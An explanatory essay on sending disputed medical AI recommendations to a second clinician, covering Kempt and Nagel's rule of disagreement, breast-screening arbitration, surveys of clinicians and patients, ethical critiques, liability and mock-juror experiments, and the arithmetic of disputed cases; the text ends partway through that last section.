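# Second opinions for disputed AI recommendations in medicine: what asking another clinician can and cannot resolve

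## What it means to send a disputed AI recommendation to another clinician

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and propose treatments. A clinician usually makes the final decision, and sometimes disagrees with the AI's recommendation. One proposal for such cases is to ask another clinician for a second opinion.

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray as normal, but an AI program marks a spot in the left lung as abnormal. The radiologist can follow the AI and report the spot, overrule it and sign off the X-ray as normal, ask another clinician to look at the image, or gather more evidence, perhaps with a CT scan or an X-ray from last year. The radiologist is the first clinician, who is in charge of the patient and whose judgement the AI contradicts. The colleague they ask is the second clinician, and the X-ray is a disputed case.

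In practice clinicians mix these responses. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, several radiologists described reading the X-ray, forming a preliminary diagnosis, checking the AI's output and then comparing it with the film. Some disputes presumably end there, before a colleague is consulted. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 consultant cardiologists in the UK what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them about coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Most often, they said they would order more tests. Many would seek a colleague's opinion or go back through the patient's records, and a few would do nothing further. A new test has the advantage of adding evidence, while a colleague can only reassess the evidence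 already available.

### What the AI produces, and why a dispute with it is unusual

A medical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. The simplest output is a yes or no. EchoGo Pro, a program that analyses ultrasound films of the heart under stress, reports a high or low risk of severe coronary disease, or rejects the scan as too poor to read. Mahdavi and colleagues compared it with cardiologists in 854 patients from a clinical trial. Both gave a definite answer in 625 cases and differed in 113 of them, or 18%. In 77 of those disputes, the cardiologist found disease and the software reported low risk. In the other 36, the software reported high risk and the cardiologist found no disease. The software rejected another 222 scans, nearly all of which the cardiologists could read, so it gave no result for them to dispute.

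Other systems return a score, which can't conflict with a clinician's judgment until someone decides how high it must be to count as a warning. Systems that mark a region of a scan can mark a different spot from the radiologist even when both classify the scan as abnormal. Disagreements over treatment are even less clear-cut, because two different treatments can both be reasonable. According to the review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, AI proposals differed from the initial decisions of tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists decide a cancer patient's treatment, in 23.6% to 37.9% of cases.

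Two radiologists who disagree about a spot on a chest image can discuss it. If one says it is a nodule, the other can reply that it is a skin fold and point out that the line continues past the lung, and one of them may change their mind. An AI program's mark stays the same whatever the radiologist says. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Kempt and Nagel, two ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, argue for a human second clinician because of this difference and because software cannot bear responsibility.

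The clinician and the AI may also be working from different information. The cardiologists whom Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed attributed disputes mainly to the AI's lack of the patient's history, other illnesses and wider clinical context. It is also hard to know how much authority to give the AI. A doctor usually has some idea whether a colleague is senior, junior or about equal. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians who use AI to assess possible melanomas likened it to a colleague with more expertise, while others likened it to a peer or someone less expert.

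### Second opinions and the rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel use "second opinion" broadly, to mean any established way of sharing the work of diagnosis. They classify second opinions by who or what prompts them.

A patient who doubts a diagnosis or wonders whether an operation is necessary can ask a different doctor for a second opinion. That doctor may confirm the diagnosis, reject it, or find too little evidence to support any diagnosis.

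A physician can also ask for a second opinion, typically because they are unsure or because a colleague knows the disease better. These requests are mostly informal and not always distinct from casual advice between colleagues. Kempt and Nagel nonetheless say that the physician who asks must share all the evidence, including any that might lead to an unwelcome answer, and that the one who replies must take as much care as with a first diagnosis.

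Finally, an institution can require a second opinion regardless of what the doctor or patient feels about the case. In German breast screening, a second expert routinely checks the first expert's reading. Tumour boards and similar conferences are also second opinions of this kind.

Kempt and Nagel propose a rule of disagreement for using AI in second opinions. The AI, an autonomous diagnostic system, checks the first clinician's diagnosis. If it agrees, the clinician may proceed. If it contradicts the clinician, "it shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". They apply the rule to all three settings, so a patient who wants reassurance could get it from an AI that agrees with the doctor, and would need another physician only if the AI disagreed.

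The second clinician's opinion is sometimes called a "third opinion", which can be confusing. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a shorter piece for a general audience, Kempt and Nagel count the AI's opinion as the second, so they call the further physician's tie-breaking view a human third opinion. Surveys that ask about a "third opinion" also mean the second clinician's.

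The rule covers only AI systems that form a complete diagnosis of their own, not those that supply background information or solve part of the problem. It also assumes that doctors are available. Where there are none, Kempt and Nagel think the need for some diagnosis outweighs the worry about who is responsible for it. The rule applies when an AI "contradicts" the first clinician, but the introduction to their paper has the AI deviating "too far", which would let small differences pass. The two wordings mean the same thing for a yes-or-no output, but for a score or a treatment plan somebody has to decide what counts as too far.

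### Double reading and arbitration

Much of the evidence on what happens to disputed cases comes from breast screening, where programmes were already sending disagreements to further readers before AI arrived. A screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recalls some of them for further tests. In the United States a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, sometimes with computer assistance, but many programmes elsewhere use double reading. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes how this works: two readers review each mammogram independently, and where necessary a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether the woman needs further assessment, a step called arbitration. Double reading finds more cancers while keeping recalls low, but it takes a lot of staff time, and readers are scarce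 worldwide.

Local practice varies more than this outline suggests. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), an arbitration panel reviews cases according to local protocols (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). The second reader may or may not know what the first one decided, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, so the second reading is not always independent.

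In such a system, AI can replace the second reader, and disagreements between the AI and the remaining human reader can go to arbitration as before. In one retrospective study of 50,000 women from two NHS centres (abstract carried by the Institut National du Cancer), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, and the arrangement with AI was no worse than two human readers, within a 5% margin.

Arbitration is still a special case of asking another clinician. The question is narrow (whether to recall the woman), everyone looks at the same kind of image, and years of follow-up can show who was right. The arbitrators' verdict also settles the matter for the time being, whereas under Kempt and Nagel's rule the first clinician still decides on the final diagnosis and is usually legally liable for it.

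### Measuring who is right

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and ten of them have cancer. An AI system flags eight of the ten and 99 of the 990 healthy women.

Its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that it clears, is 891 out of 990, or 90%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. The last figure is much lower than the other two because healthy women far outnumber women with the disease.

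The system gives each mammogram a score and flags those that score above a threshold called the *operating point*. At a higher operating point, it might flag seven of the cancers and 33 healthy women. Sensitivity then falls to 70%, specificity rises to almost 97%, and positive predictive value rises to 17.5%. The software is the same, but someone has chosen a different setting. Researchers also treat the operating point as a choice. In one screening project, covered in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, they tried seventeen ways of adding AI to the workflow, with different operating points.

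The AI's operating point largely determines how many cases reach the second clinician. If, at the lower operating point, a first reader recalls seven of the eight women with cancer whom the AI flags and clears everyone else, the reader and the AI disagree about 100 women, one of whom has cancer. The second clinician has to find her without recalling too many of the other 99.

Knowing only that a case is disputed tells the second clinician little about whom to believe. In two studies of disagreements between clinicians and AI, one side was right much more often than the other, but it was not the same side in both. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI flagged a cancer in 236 readings where a consultant saw none. The AI was right in 157 and wrong in 79. Those figures should not be applied to ordinary screening, because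 cancers that the consultants missed and the AI caught made up about 8% of all the consultants' readings, so the test set must have held far more cancer than a screening population does. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested the software on children with brittle bones, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them.

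### What doctors, students and patients want

Many doctors say they would seek another opinion if an AI and a physician disagreed. In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado (2024) surveyed physicians at a large private hospital in São Paulo between August and October 2022 about two hypothetical disputes. If the AI and physicians were equally accurate, 53.1% (86 of 162) would request a third opinion and 44.4% would follow the physician. If the AI was more accurate, 67.5% (108 of 160) would request a third opinion and 18.1% would follow the physician.

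In the second version, support for the physician fell by 26 percentage points, but support for simply following the AI rose only from one respondent to 18, about 11%. Support for a third opinion rose more. These physicians seem to have wanted a human to endorse the AI's answer before they acted on it, even when they knew that the AI had the better record. However, the survey is weak evidence about doctors in general, because only 2.4% of the 7,457 physicians who received it took part, and Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suspect that those who did were keener on technology than most.

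In a 2026 study by Mahdavi and colleagues, cardiologists said how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action when an AI disagreed. The average was 69% when they had diagnosed disease and the AI contradicted them, and 65% when the AI reported disease they had not found. In the first situation, cardiologists who trusted AI more also required more confidence in their own diagnosis.

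Medical students have mostly sided with the doctor. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 844 students starting their degrees in Munich in October 2019, 91.9% of the intake. If a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed over treatment, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, 8.4% that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% that the patient should choose. These shares overlap because the students rated each statement separately. *Will artificial intelligence change medical life?* (Elkashif, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 441 students and interns at Tanta University in Egypt between November 2024 and March 2025. There, 59.0% favoured the physician's opinion, 27.9% the patient's choice and 13.2% the AI's opinion. The lower support for the physician in the later survey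 may not reflect a change over time, because the country and the form of the question also differed. Neither set of results includes a third opinion among the answers, so we can't tell from them how many students would have preferred one.

The best-known figure for patients has the same gap. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, report that 96.2% preferred the physician's diagnosis to the AI's, but that percentage counts only patients who chose one or the other. Of all 229 patients, who were waiting for scans in Cologne between February and May 2020, 66.8% chose the physician, 2.6% chose the AI and 24.5% were undecided. Some of the undecided may have wanted an independent medical assessment, which the questionnaire did not offer as an option. Patients could talk more freely in the focus groups of *Patients’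 Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, and there they did stress the importance of such an assessment, particularly when the attending physician doubted the AI.

Patients' support for a doctor who disagrees with an AI also depends on what the doctor is disputing. In the randomised experiment *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants rated radiologists lower for dismissing something the AI had found and recommending less testing. On average, they did not mind when a radiologist went further than the AI.

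All of these are opinions about imagined disputes, and clinicians can behave quite differently when they face one. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who read brain scans remotely, only 2 of 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own reading. But in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, then saw the AI's recommendation, and switched to the AI's answer in 395 of 499 disputes. Professors switched in 66% of their disputes and senior residents in 84%. The AI's answer was correct in 379 of the 395 cases where clinicians adopted it. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of 104 cases.

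## Why another clinician: the argument from reasons and responsibility

In the study of ear diseases, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were nearly always right to do so. If an AI is that accurate, it isn't obvious why a disputed case should go to another human, who may well be worse at the task. Kempt and Nagel's reason doesn't depend on who is more accurate. They think another clinician, unlike an AI, can argue about a diagnosis and share responsibility for it.

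### From two doctors to a doctor and a machine

Kempt and Nagel begin with disputes between doctors. Suppose a physician diagnoses pneumonia, and a colleague looking at the same X-ray and blood results diagnoses heart failure. Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at assessing it. Kempt and Nagel count fully licensed physicians as peers and give their opinions equal weight, so the physician should become less confident when the colleague disagrees. The physician can keep the original diagnosis but, being responsible for the final decision, must justify setting the colleague's view aside.

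The physician and a colleague can settle the matter by talking. The colleague might point to the patient's swollen ankles, and the physician to a high fever. One may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another test. For Kempt and Nagel, this exchange of reasons is what resolves a disagreement. Picking a side without it decides the case but leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Now suppose that an AI, rather than a colleague, diagnoses heart failure. The physician can mention the fever, but that won't change the AI's output. They could adjust the software's settings until its output matched their own diagnosis, but then it would no longer be a check on their judgement. According to Kempt and Nagel, the physician can't responsibly adopt the AI's diagnosis, because they have no way to confirm it and nobody else takes responsibility for it. They can't responsibly reject it either,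 because it may be right and they can't explain where it went wrong.

Consulting another physician gets them out of this position. The first clinician has someone to discuss the case with, and if the two agree, "not only a machine, but two physicians confirmed the diagnosis". If the AI had agreed from the start, the consultation would have been unnecessary. Kempt and Nagel let the clinician treat an AI's agreement as confirming evidence, like a reading from any other reliable tool.

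The rule of disagreement doesn't cover cases in which the two physicians also disagree. Presumably the first clinician then decides, as after any other second opinion, but now they have heard the reasons against their view. The argument doesn't require the physicians to be exact peers, which matters because Kempt and Nagel note that doctors often consult a colleague for their special expertise.

### The colleague who dies

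Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. They think the same applies to an AI's dissenting diagnosis.

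The accident removes both the colleague's explanation and their accountability, so it helps to consider the two separately. Suppose the colleague left a note about a fracture that the physician had overlooked. The physician looks at the X-ray again, sees the fracture and changes the diagnosis. That seems perfectly responsible, even though the dead colleague cannot be held accountable. Now suppose the colleague is alive and accountable but refuses to explain the diagnosis. Adopting it seems hardly better than adopting the dead colleague's unexplained diagnosis. If these judgements are right, the missing explanation matters much more to the analogy than the missing accountability. The analogy would then not apply to an AI that could point out the fracture, even though nobody can hold the AI responsible.

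The verdict on the original case may also be too strict. Suppose the colleague was right in nine out of ten past disputes with this physician, and there is nobody else to ask. Ignoring the colleague's diagnosis would then probably be bad for the patient. Kempt and Nagel would reply that a track record is a general argument, which doesn't apply to a specific disagreement. But doctors often act on general records, as when they trust a blood test because they know how often it is wrong. The analogy better supports looking for another physician while one is available, which is all the rule of disagreement requires.

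### Deferring to the AI

One alternative is for the clinician to follow the AI. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, trace this position to two pairs of philosophers and scientists who hold it with reservations.

Bjerring and Busch argue that if an AI is better than doctors at a task, a doctor who wants to form the most accurate belief should align their verdict with the AI's. They have reservations about this because they think the doctor will then violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They also accept that a doctor's practical know-how can sometimes excuse departing from the AI's advice, but they expect the doctor to show that it does.

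Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an AI that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist doesn't know how the AI reached its answer, so they can't easily judge how much weight to give it. But the AI's developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so its answer is a little like a pooled opinion. Grote and Berens therefore think deferring to the AI "would seem like a reasonable choice".

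If the AI is right more often than the clinician in a certain kind of dispute, deferring to it in those cases will help more patients. Kempt and Nagel discuss a version of this argument that compares AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and society accepts some risk of side effects and has rules for compensating those who are harmed. Perhaps society could treat a certified AI the same way. Kempt and Nagel answer that physicians must still make their own diagnosis, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. This reply seems too quick, because a doctor is responsible for prescribing a poorly understood drug and could likewise be responsible for choosing to follow an AI.

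Pozzi and colleagues object to deference on other grounds. They think that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs compared with doctors. They also point out that the doctor and the AI may have different evidence, because a patient can tell the doctor things that the AI can't process. And an accurate diagnosis doesn't determine which treatment is best for someone who is particularly afraid of a side effect. These objections matter a lot when the dispute is about treatment, but much less when a well-tested program and a radiologist read the same image to answer the same narrow question.

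### Leaving the clinician free to overrule

The opposite approach gives the clinician the last word. Pozzi and colleagues find it in several official documents. The American Medical Association recommends that, with few exceptions, a human should be able to intervene or override an AI's output in medical decisions. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance also calls for clinicians to have this power. The 2018 Montreal Declaration requires a human to make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life or quality of life, where time and circumstances permit.

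Patients seem to want this too. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Germany and the Netherlands who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that put them at risk. They presented scenarios in which AI played a growing part in deciding who should get a defibrillator. The last scenario had no doctor in the consultation room. Every participant found that unacceptable, and they insisted that a human must remain responsible for the final decision. A single doctor would satisfy this demand, so the interviews support human responsibility more than a second clinician.

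Pozzi and colleagues complain that the official documents leave clinicians to work out when they should overrule an AI. A clinician who dislikes algorithms could use this freedom to ignore a reliable one. They cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where a human overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They admit that few similar accidents with medical AI have been documented. The study of ear diseases is more relevant, because clinicians who rejected the AI's answer in that study were usually wrong.

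However, Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the documents give clinicians the power to overrule the AI but don't advise them to do so whenever they disagree with it. This power conflicts less with the rule of disagreement than it first appears, because the rule still lets the first clinician overrule the AI but requires them to consult a colleague first.

### Whether agreement needs a justification too

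Kempt and Nagel ask for another physician only when the AI disagrees with the first. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, think this is arbitrary. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and can find out only by comparing their reasoning. That comparison also helps each of them judge how good the other is. A clinician can't compare reasoning with an opaque AI, whether it agrees or disagrees. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that if disagreement calls for another physician, agreement does too. Every case would then go to a second clinician and the AI would save no time, which they regard as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

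A defender of the rule can answer with arithmetic. Suppose the clinician and the AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both will be right in about 810, both wrong in about 10, and they will disagree in about 180. Their shared answer is correct in 810 of the 820 cases where they agree, or almost 99%, but each is right in only half of the cases where they disagree. If second clinicians are scarce, it makes sense to send them the 180 disputed cases. The AI's agreement is good evidence here even though nobody knows its reasons.

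This answer assumes that the clinician's errors and the AI's are independent. If both were wrong in the same 100 cases, they would never disagree, and the clinician would learn nothing from the AI's agreement. Pozzi and colleagues call it "false confirmation" when an AI's agreement makes a clinician more confident in a wrong decision. So Jongsma and Sand are right that clinicians need grounds for treating agreement as confirmation. But a hospital could provide those grounds by testing how often the AI and clinicians make the same errors, without sending every patient's case to a second clinician.

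Jongsma and Sand also concede that opacity matters less for fairly simple tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer from its appearance. For harder tasks, they suggest making AI easier to interpret and training doctors to oversee it, including checking for declining accuracy and poor input data.

### Do doctors really exchange reasons?

Another objection is that Kempt and Nagel idealise human second opinions. Many involve no discussion between the doctors. In breast screening, one of their own examples, two readers can record their verdicts without speaking to each other. A patient who seeks a second opinion may never put the two doctors in touch.

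Some clinicians also find an extra verdict useful with little explanation. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a few highly experienced clinicians said they turned to AI when their own judgement left them unsure about a diagnosis. One general practitioner said having the AI was "just like having another person in the room".

Kempt and Nagel can reply that they are describing how second opinions ought to work. They say that the final diagnosis should "ideally" draw on both opinions and include a justification for any difference between them. But if a colleague's unexplained verdict is an acceptable second opinion, then the lack of an explanation can't be enough to rule out an AI's. If it isn't acceptable, much existing practice also falls short, and sending a disputed case to another clinician will help only if the two clinicians talk. A hospital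 that asks the second clinician to tick a box marked "agree with AI" or "agree with radiologist" gets a third vote on the case without any exchange of reasons.

### When the AI can argue back

Kempt and Nagel wrote their 2021 paper with pattern-detecting software in mind. They considered tools such as LIME, which estimates which features of the input contributed most to an AI's answer, but doubted that such tools could provide reasons. If a tool highlights the edge of the left lung, the physician still has to work out why that area might matter, so the resulting explanation is partly the physician's own.

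Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can give reasons for their answers and reply to objections. If a doctor asks about a diagnosis of pneumonia, the model can cite the fever, a laboratory result and a clinical guideline. These reasons may not be what led the model to its answer, but Kempt and Nagel don't hold doctors to that standard either. They say that doctors explain a diagnosis by referring to the evidence and theories that support it, rather than to what went on in their heads. A language model can provide this kind of explanation, and the doctor can check it against the patient's records.

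It is less clear that language models respond to reasons as a good colleague would. They tend to move towards a clinician's opinion after seeing it. This helps when the clinician is an expert who supplies useful context, but misleading input worsens many models' diagnoses. A colleague who gave way to good and bad objections alike would be little use in a dispute. Explanations can also mislead the doctor, and Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations may create a false sense of justification.

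Kempt and Nagel's premise therefore still fits a program such as EchoGo Pro, which reports only a high or low risk of heart disease, but it no longer fits AI in general. When an AI can discuss the case, the argument for a second clinician has to rely more on responsibility or on evidence that a second clinician improves the decision.

### When the first clinician may decide alone

Three months after the rule of disagreement appeared, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) gave the first clinician more freedom in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*. They distinguish kinds of conflict using the example of a physician who uses AI to check three breast cancer patients.

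With one patient, the physician writes down the wrong treatment history and plans a first-time treatment, while the AI correctly refers to earlier treatments. This is a *mistake* by the physician, who should follow the AI. With another, the AI misreads the images and reports very advanced cancer in a woman who has no complaints. This is a *malfunction*, and the physician should disregard the AI's report. With a third, the physician finds no cancer and the AI detects an early stage of the disease, but the physician can see how the AI might have reached its conclusion. Kempt and colleagues call this a *meaningful disagreement*.

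In a meaningful disagreement, the physician has to consider the AI's diagnosis and needs reasons to reject it. A physician who has such reasons may break the tie themselves. Kempt and colleagues call this the physician's "prerogative to be wrong", and they don't require the physician to ask a colleague first.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule of disagreement, which requires another physician whenever the AI contradicts the first. One solution would be to apply the rule only when the physician can't follow the basis of the AI's answer. That would also send fewer cases to second clinicians.

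A physician often can't tell which kind of conflict they are in. The physician who recorded the wrong treatment history presumably thinks the AI is malfunctioning or that this is an honest difference of opinion. A colleague who opens the patient's file may spot the error within a minute. This is a practical reason to ask for a second opinion, whether or not an AI can give reasons.

Kempt and colleagues also worry that AI will change how physicians make their first diagnosis. Physicians may become reluctant to suggest rare diseases, because being wrong has worse consequences when an AI has disagreed. Or they may look at the AI's answer first and adjust their own to match, so that no disagreement occurs and the rule of disagreement never applies.

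### Treating humans as the authority

Pozzi and colleagues think that deference, overruling and second opinions are all flawed because each settles a dispute by treating one party as the authority. They borrow the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's opinion gives you a reason to believe it and a reason to disregard your other evidence on the matter. If human clinicians have this status, anything useful the AI detected may be ignored.

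Pozzi and colleagues also have more specific doubts about second opinions. The second clinician may propose yet another treatment, which adds to the uncertainty. Even if the two physicians agree, they will still disagree with the AI, and the second physician has human limitations and biases like the first. There may also be no time to ask, for instance when a patient has a blood clot in the lungs. Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the dispute as useful information, which might prompt the clinician to suspend judgement, repeat a test, gather more evidence or choose a treatment somewhere between the two proposals. They conclude that no standard protocol can suit every kind of disagreement.

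Some of this criticism does not apply to the rule of disagreement. Under that rule, the first clinician still makes the final diagnosis and should weigh the second clinician's reasons, so the second clinician is not an authority in Keren's sense. The second clinician also does not have to take sides, since Kempt and Nagel accept "not enough evidence" as a possible second opinion.

The criticism does reveal a gap in the rule. Two physicians who agree that a scan is normal have complied with the rule even if neither has looked closely at the spot the AI marked. Hospitals could close this gap by requiring the second clinician to comment on the AI's finding. Having no standard protocol also has a drawback, because it leaves the choice of response to the first clinician, whose judgement is in dispute.

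### Who is liable after a second opinion

A second opinion usually leaves legal liability with the first clinician, even if it changes the diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel suggest a practical reason for this arrangement, which is that it makes clear whom the law can hold liable while still encouraging doctors to work together.

A second opinion may still affect whether the first clinician is held liable. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a radiologist is liable only if their own actions harmed a patient and they were at fault. Consulting a colleague is relevant only to fault. It could be evidence that the radiologist took care, but a radiologist who overruled both the AI and a colleague, and turned out to be wrong, would presumably be harder to defend than one who overruled the AI alone.

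How much liability AI companies will bear is uncertain. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

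Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI. Pozzi and colleagues quote the part most relevant to disputes, which requires that the people overseeing such a system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to decide not to use it in a particular situation. This lets the first clinician reject an AI's recommendation, but it doesn't specify when they should do so or require them to consult anyone else.

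Some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images, as *Radiologist burnout* notes, so a lawyer could later discover that a radiologist had dismissed a correct warning. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, and Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, stressed the importance of careful documentation. In a disputed case, it would be sensible to record what the first clinician thought before seeing the AI's output, what the second clinician advised, and the first clinician's reasons for the final decision.

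### What mock jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

Bernstein and his colleagues have run experiments on how jurors might judge such cases. In the earlier one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 US adults considered a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They tended to blame the radiologist more if an AI had found the abnormality, and were more lenient if the AI had missed it too.

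Participants also judged the radiologist less severely when they knew the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* One such rate is the false discovery rate, the share of an AI's warnings that are false alarms. In the earlier screening example, this rate would be about 92.5%. A juror who knows that most of an AI's warnings are false has less reason to think a radiologist was careless to dismiss one.

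The follow-up tested whether it matters how the radiologist works with the AI. In the study, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed bleeding on a CT scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan once, compared with 53% when they read it twice.

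This favours the order that Kempt and Nagel recommend, in which clinicians make their own diagnosis before they consult the AI. But more than half of the participants still sided against the radiologist who had read the scan twice. The same radiologist did both readings, so the experiment can't show how jurors would react to a colleague's opinion. It is also unknown whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

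Researchers have run similar experiments on treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's recommendation had harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases.

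Each participant read one version of a story about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and Ella came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On average, US adults rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, German adults 5.24 and 4.73, and German physicians 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Even the lowest of these averages is above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally consider it unreasonable to reject an AI's advice.

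A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose ends up giving a non-standard one, so the lower ratings could be a reaction to the unusual treatment. A better test compares this doctor with the one who gave a non-standard dose because the AI recommended it. US adults rated the doctor who followed the AI 5.16, significantly higher than the 4.74 for the doctor who rejected its advice. German physicians also rated the doctor who followed the AI significantly higher, while German adults did not clearly distinguish between the two. The AI's support therefore seems to give a doctor some protection. Tacconelli and colleagues did not include another doctor's opinion in the story, so we don't know whether that would protect the doctor as well.

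These results give clinicians a reason to avoid disputes with AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have a reason to go along with AI, since contradicting it and being wrong can have serious consequences for them. Patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests. Going along with the AI would also undermine the rule of disagreement, because a radiologist who does so for fear of a lawsuit never sends the case to a second clinician.

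## Which cases are sent on, and which errors are never noticed

The rule of disagreement sends a case to a second clinician only when the first clinician and the AI give different answers. It would therefore miss the cases in which both give the same wrong answer, even if no clinician ever gave way to an AI for fear of a lawsuit. A second clinician, however good, can correct errors only in the cases that are sent on.

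### What counts as a disagreement

When an AI gives a yes-or-no answer, any difference between its answer and the clinician's is a dispute. The same is true when the AI gives a score, once the hospital has set a cutoff that turns the score into a yes or no, provided that the clinician also answers yes or no.

A dispute is harder to define when the clinician and the AI both give numbers. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), pathologists and an AI each estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Suppose a pathologist estimates 30% and the AI estimates 45%. A hospital could treat any gap wider than, say, ten points as a dispute, or it could ask whether the two estimates lead to different actions. If the laboratory needs at least 20% tumour cells to run a genetic test, it can run the test at either 30% or 45%. Estimates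 of 15% and 25% are closer together, but only the higher one would allow the test. Asking about actions seems better because it saves the second clinician for differences that affect the patient, although it would also send on a trivial difference between 19% and 21%.

Other systems return a ranked list of diagnoses. Suppose the AI lists pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung, in that order, and the doctor has diagnosed heart failure. This is a dispute under a strict definition, which requires the doctor's diagnosis to be first on the list, but not under a lenient one, which only requires it to be on the list. The lenient definition becomes useless as lists get longer, since a list of ten diagnoses will usually include the doctor's. Under the strict one, some cases are sent on even though the doctor would have ordered the same tests anyway. It may make more sense to ask whether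 the list contains a dangerous diagnosis that the doctor hasn't ruled out, which here would be the blood clot.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The clinician is right 85% of the time and the AI 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong.

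Both are then right in 765 cases, only the clinician in 85, only the AI in 135, and neither in 15, so they disagree in 220. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the share of disputed cases. It amounts to *h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the clinician's accuracy and *m* is the AI's. Here that is 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22.

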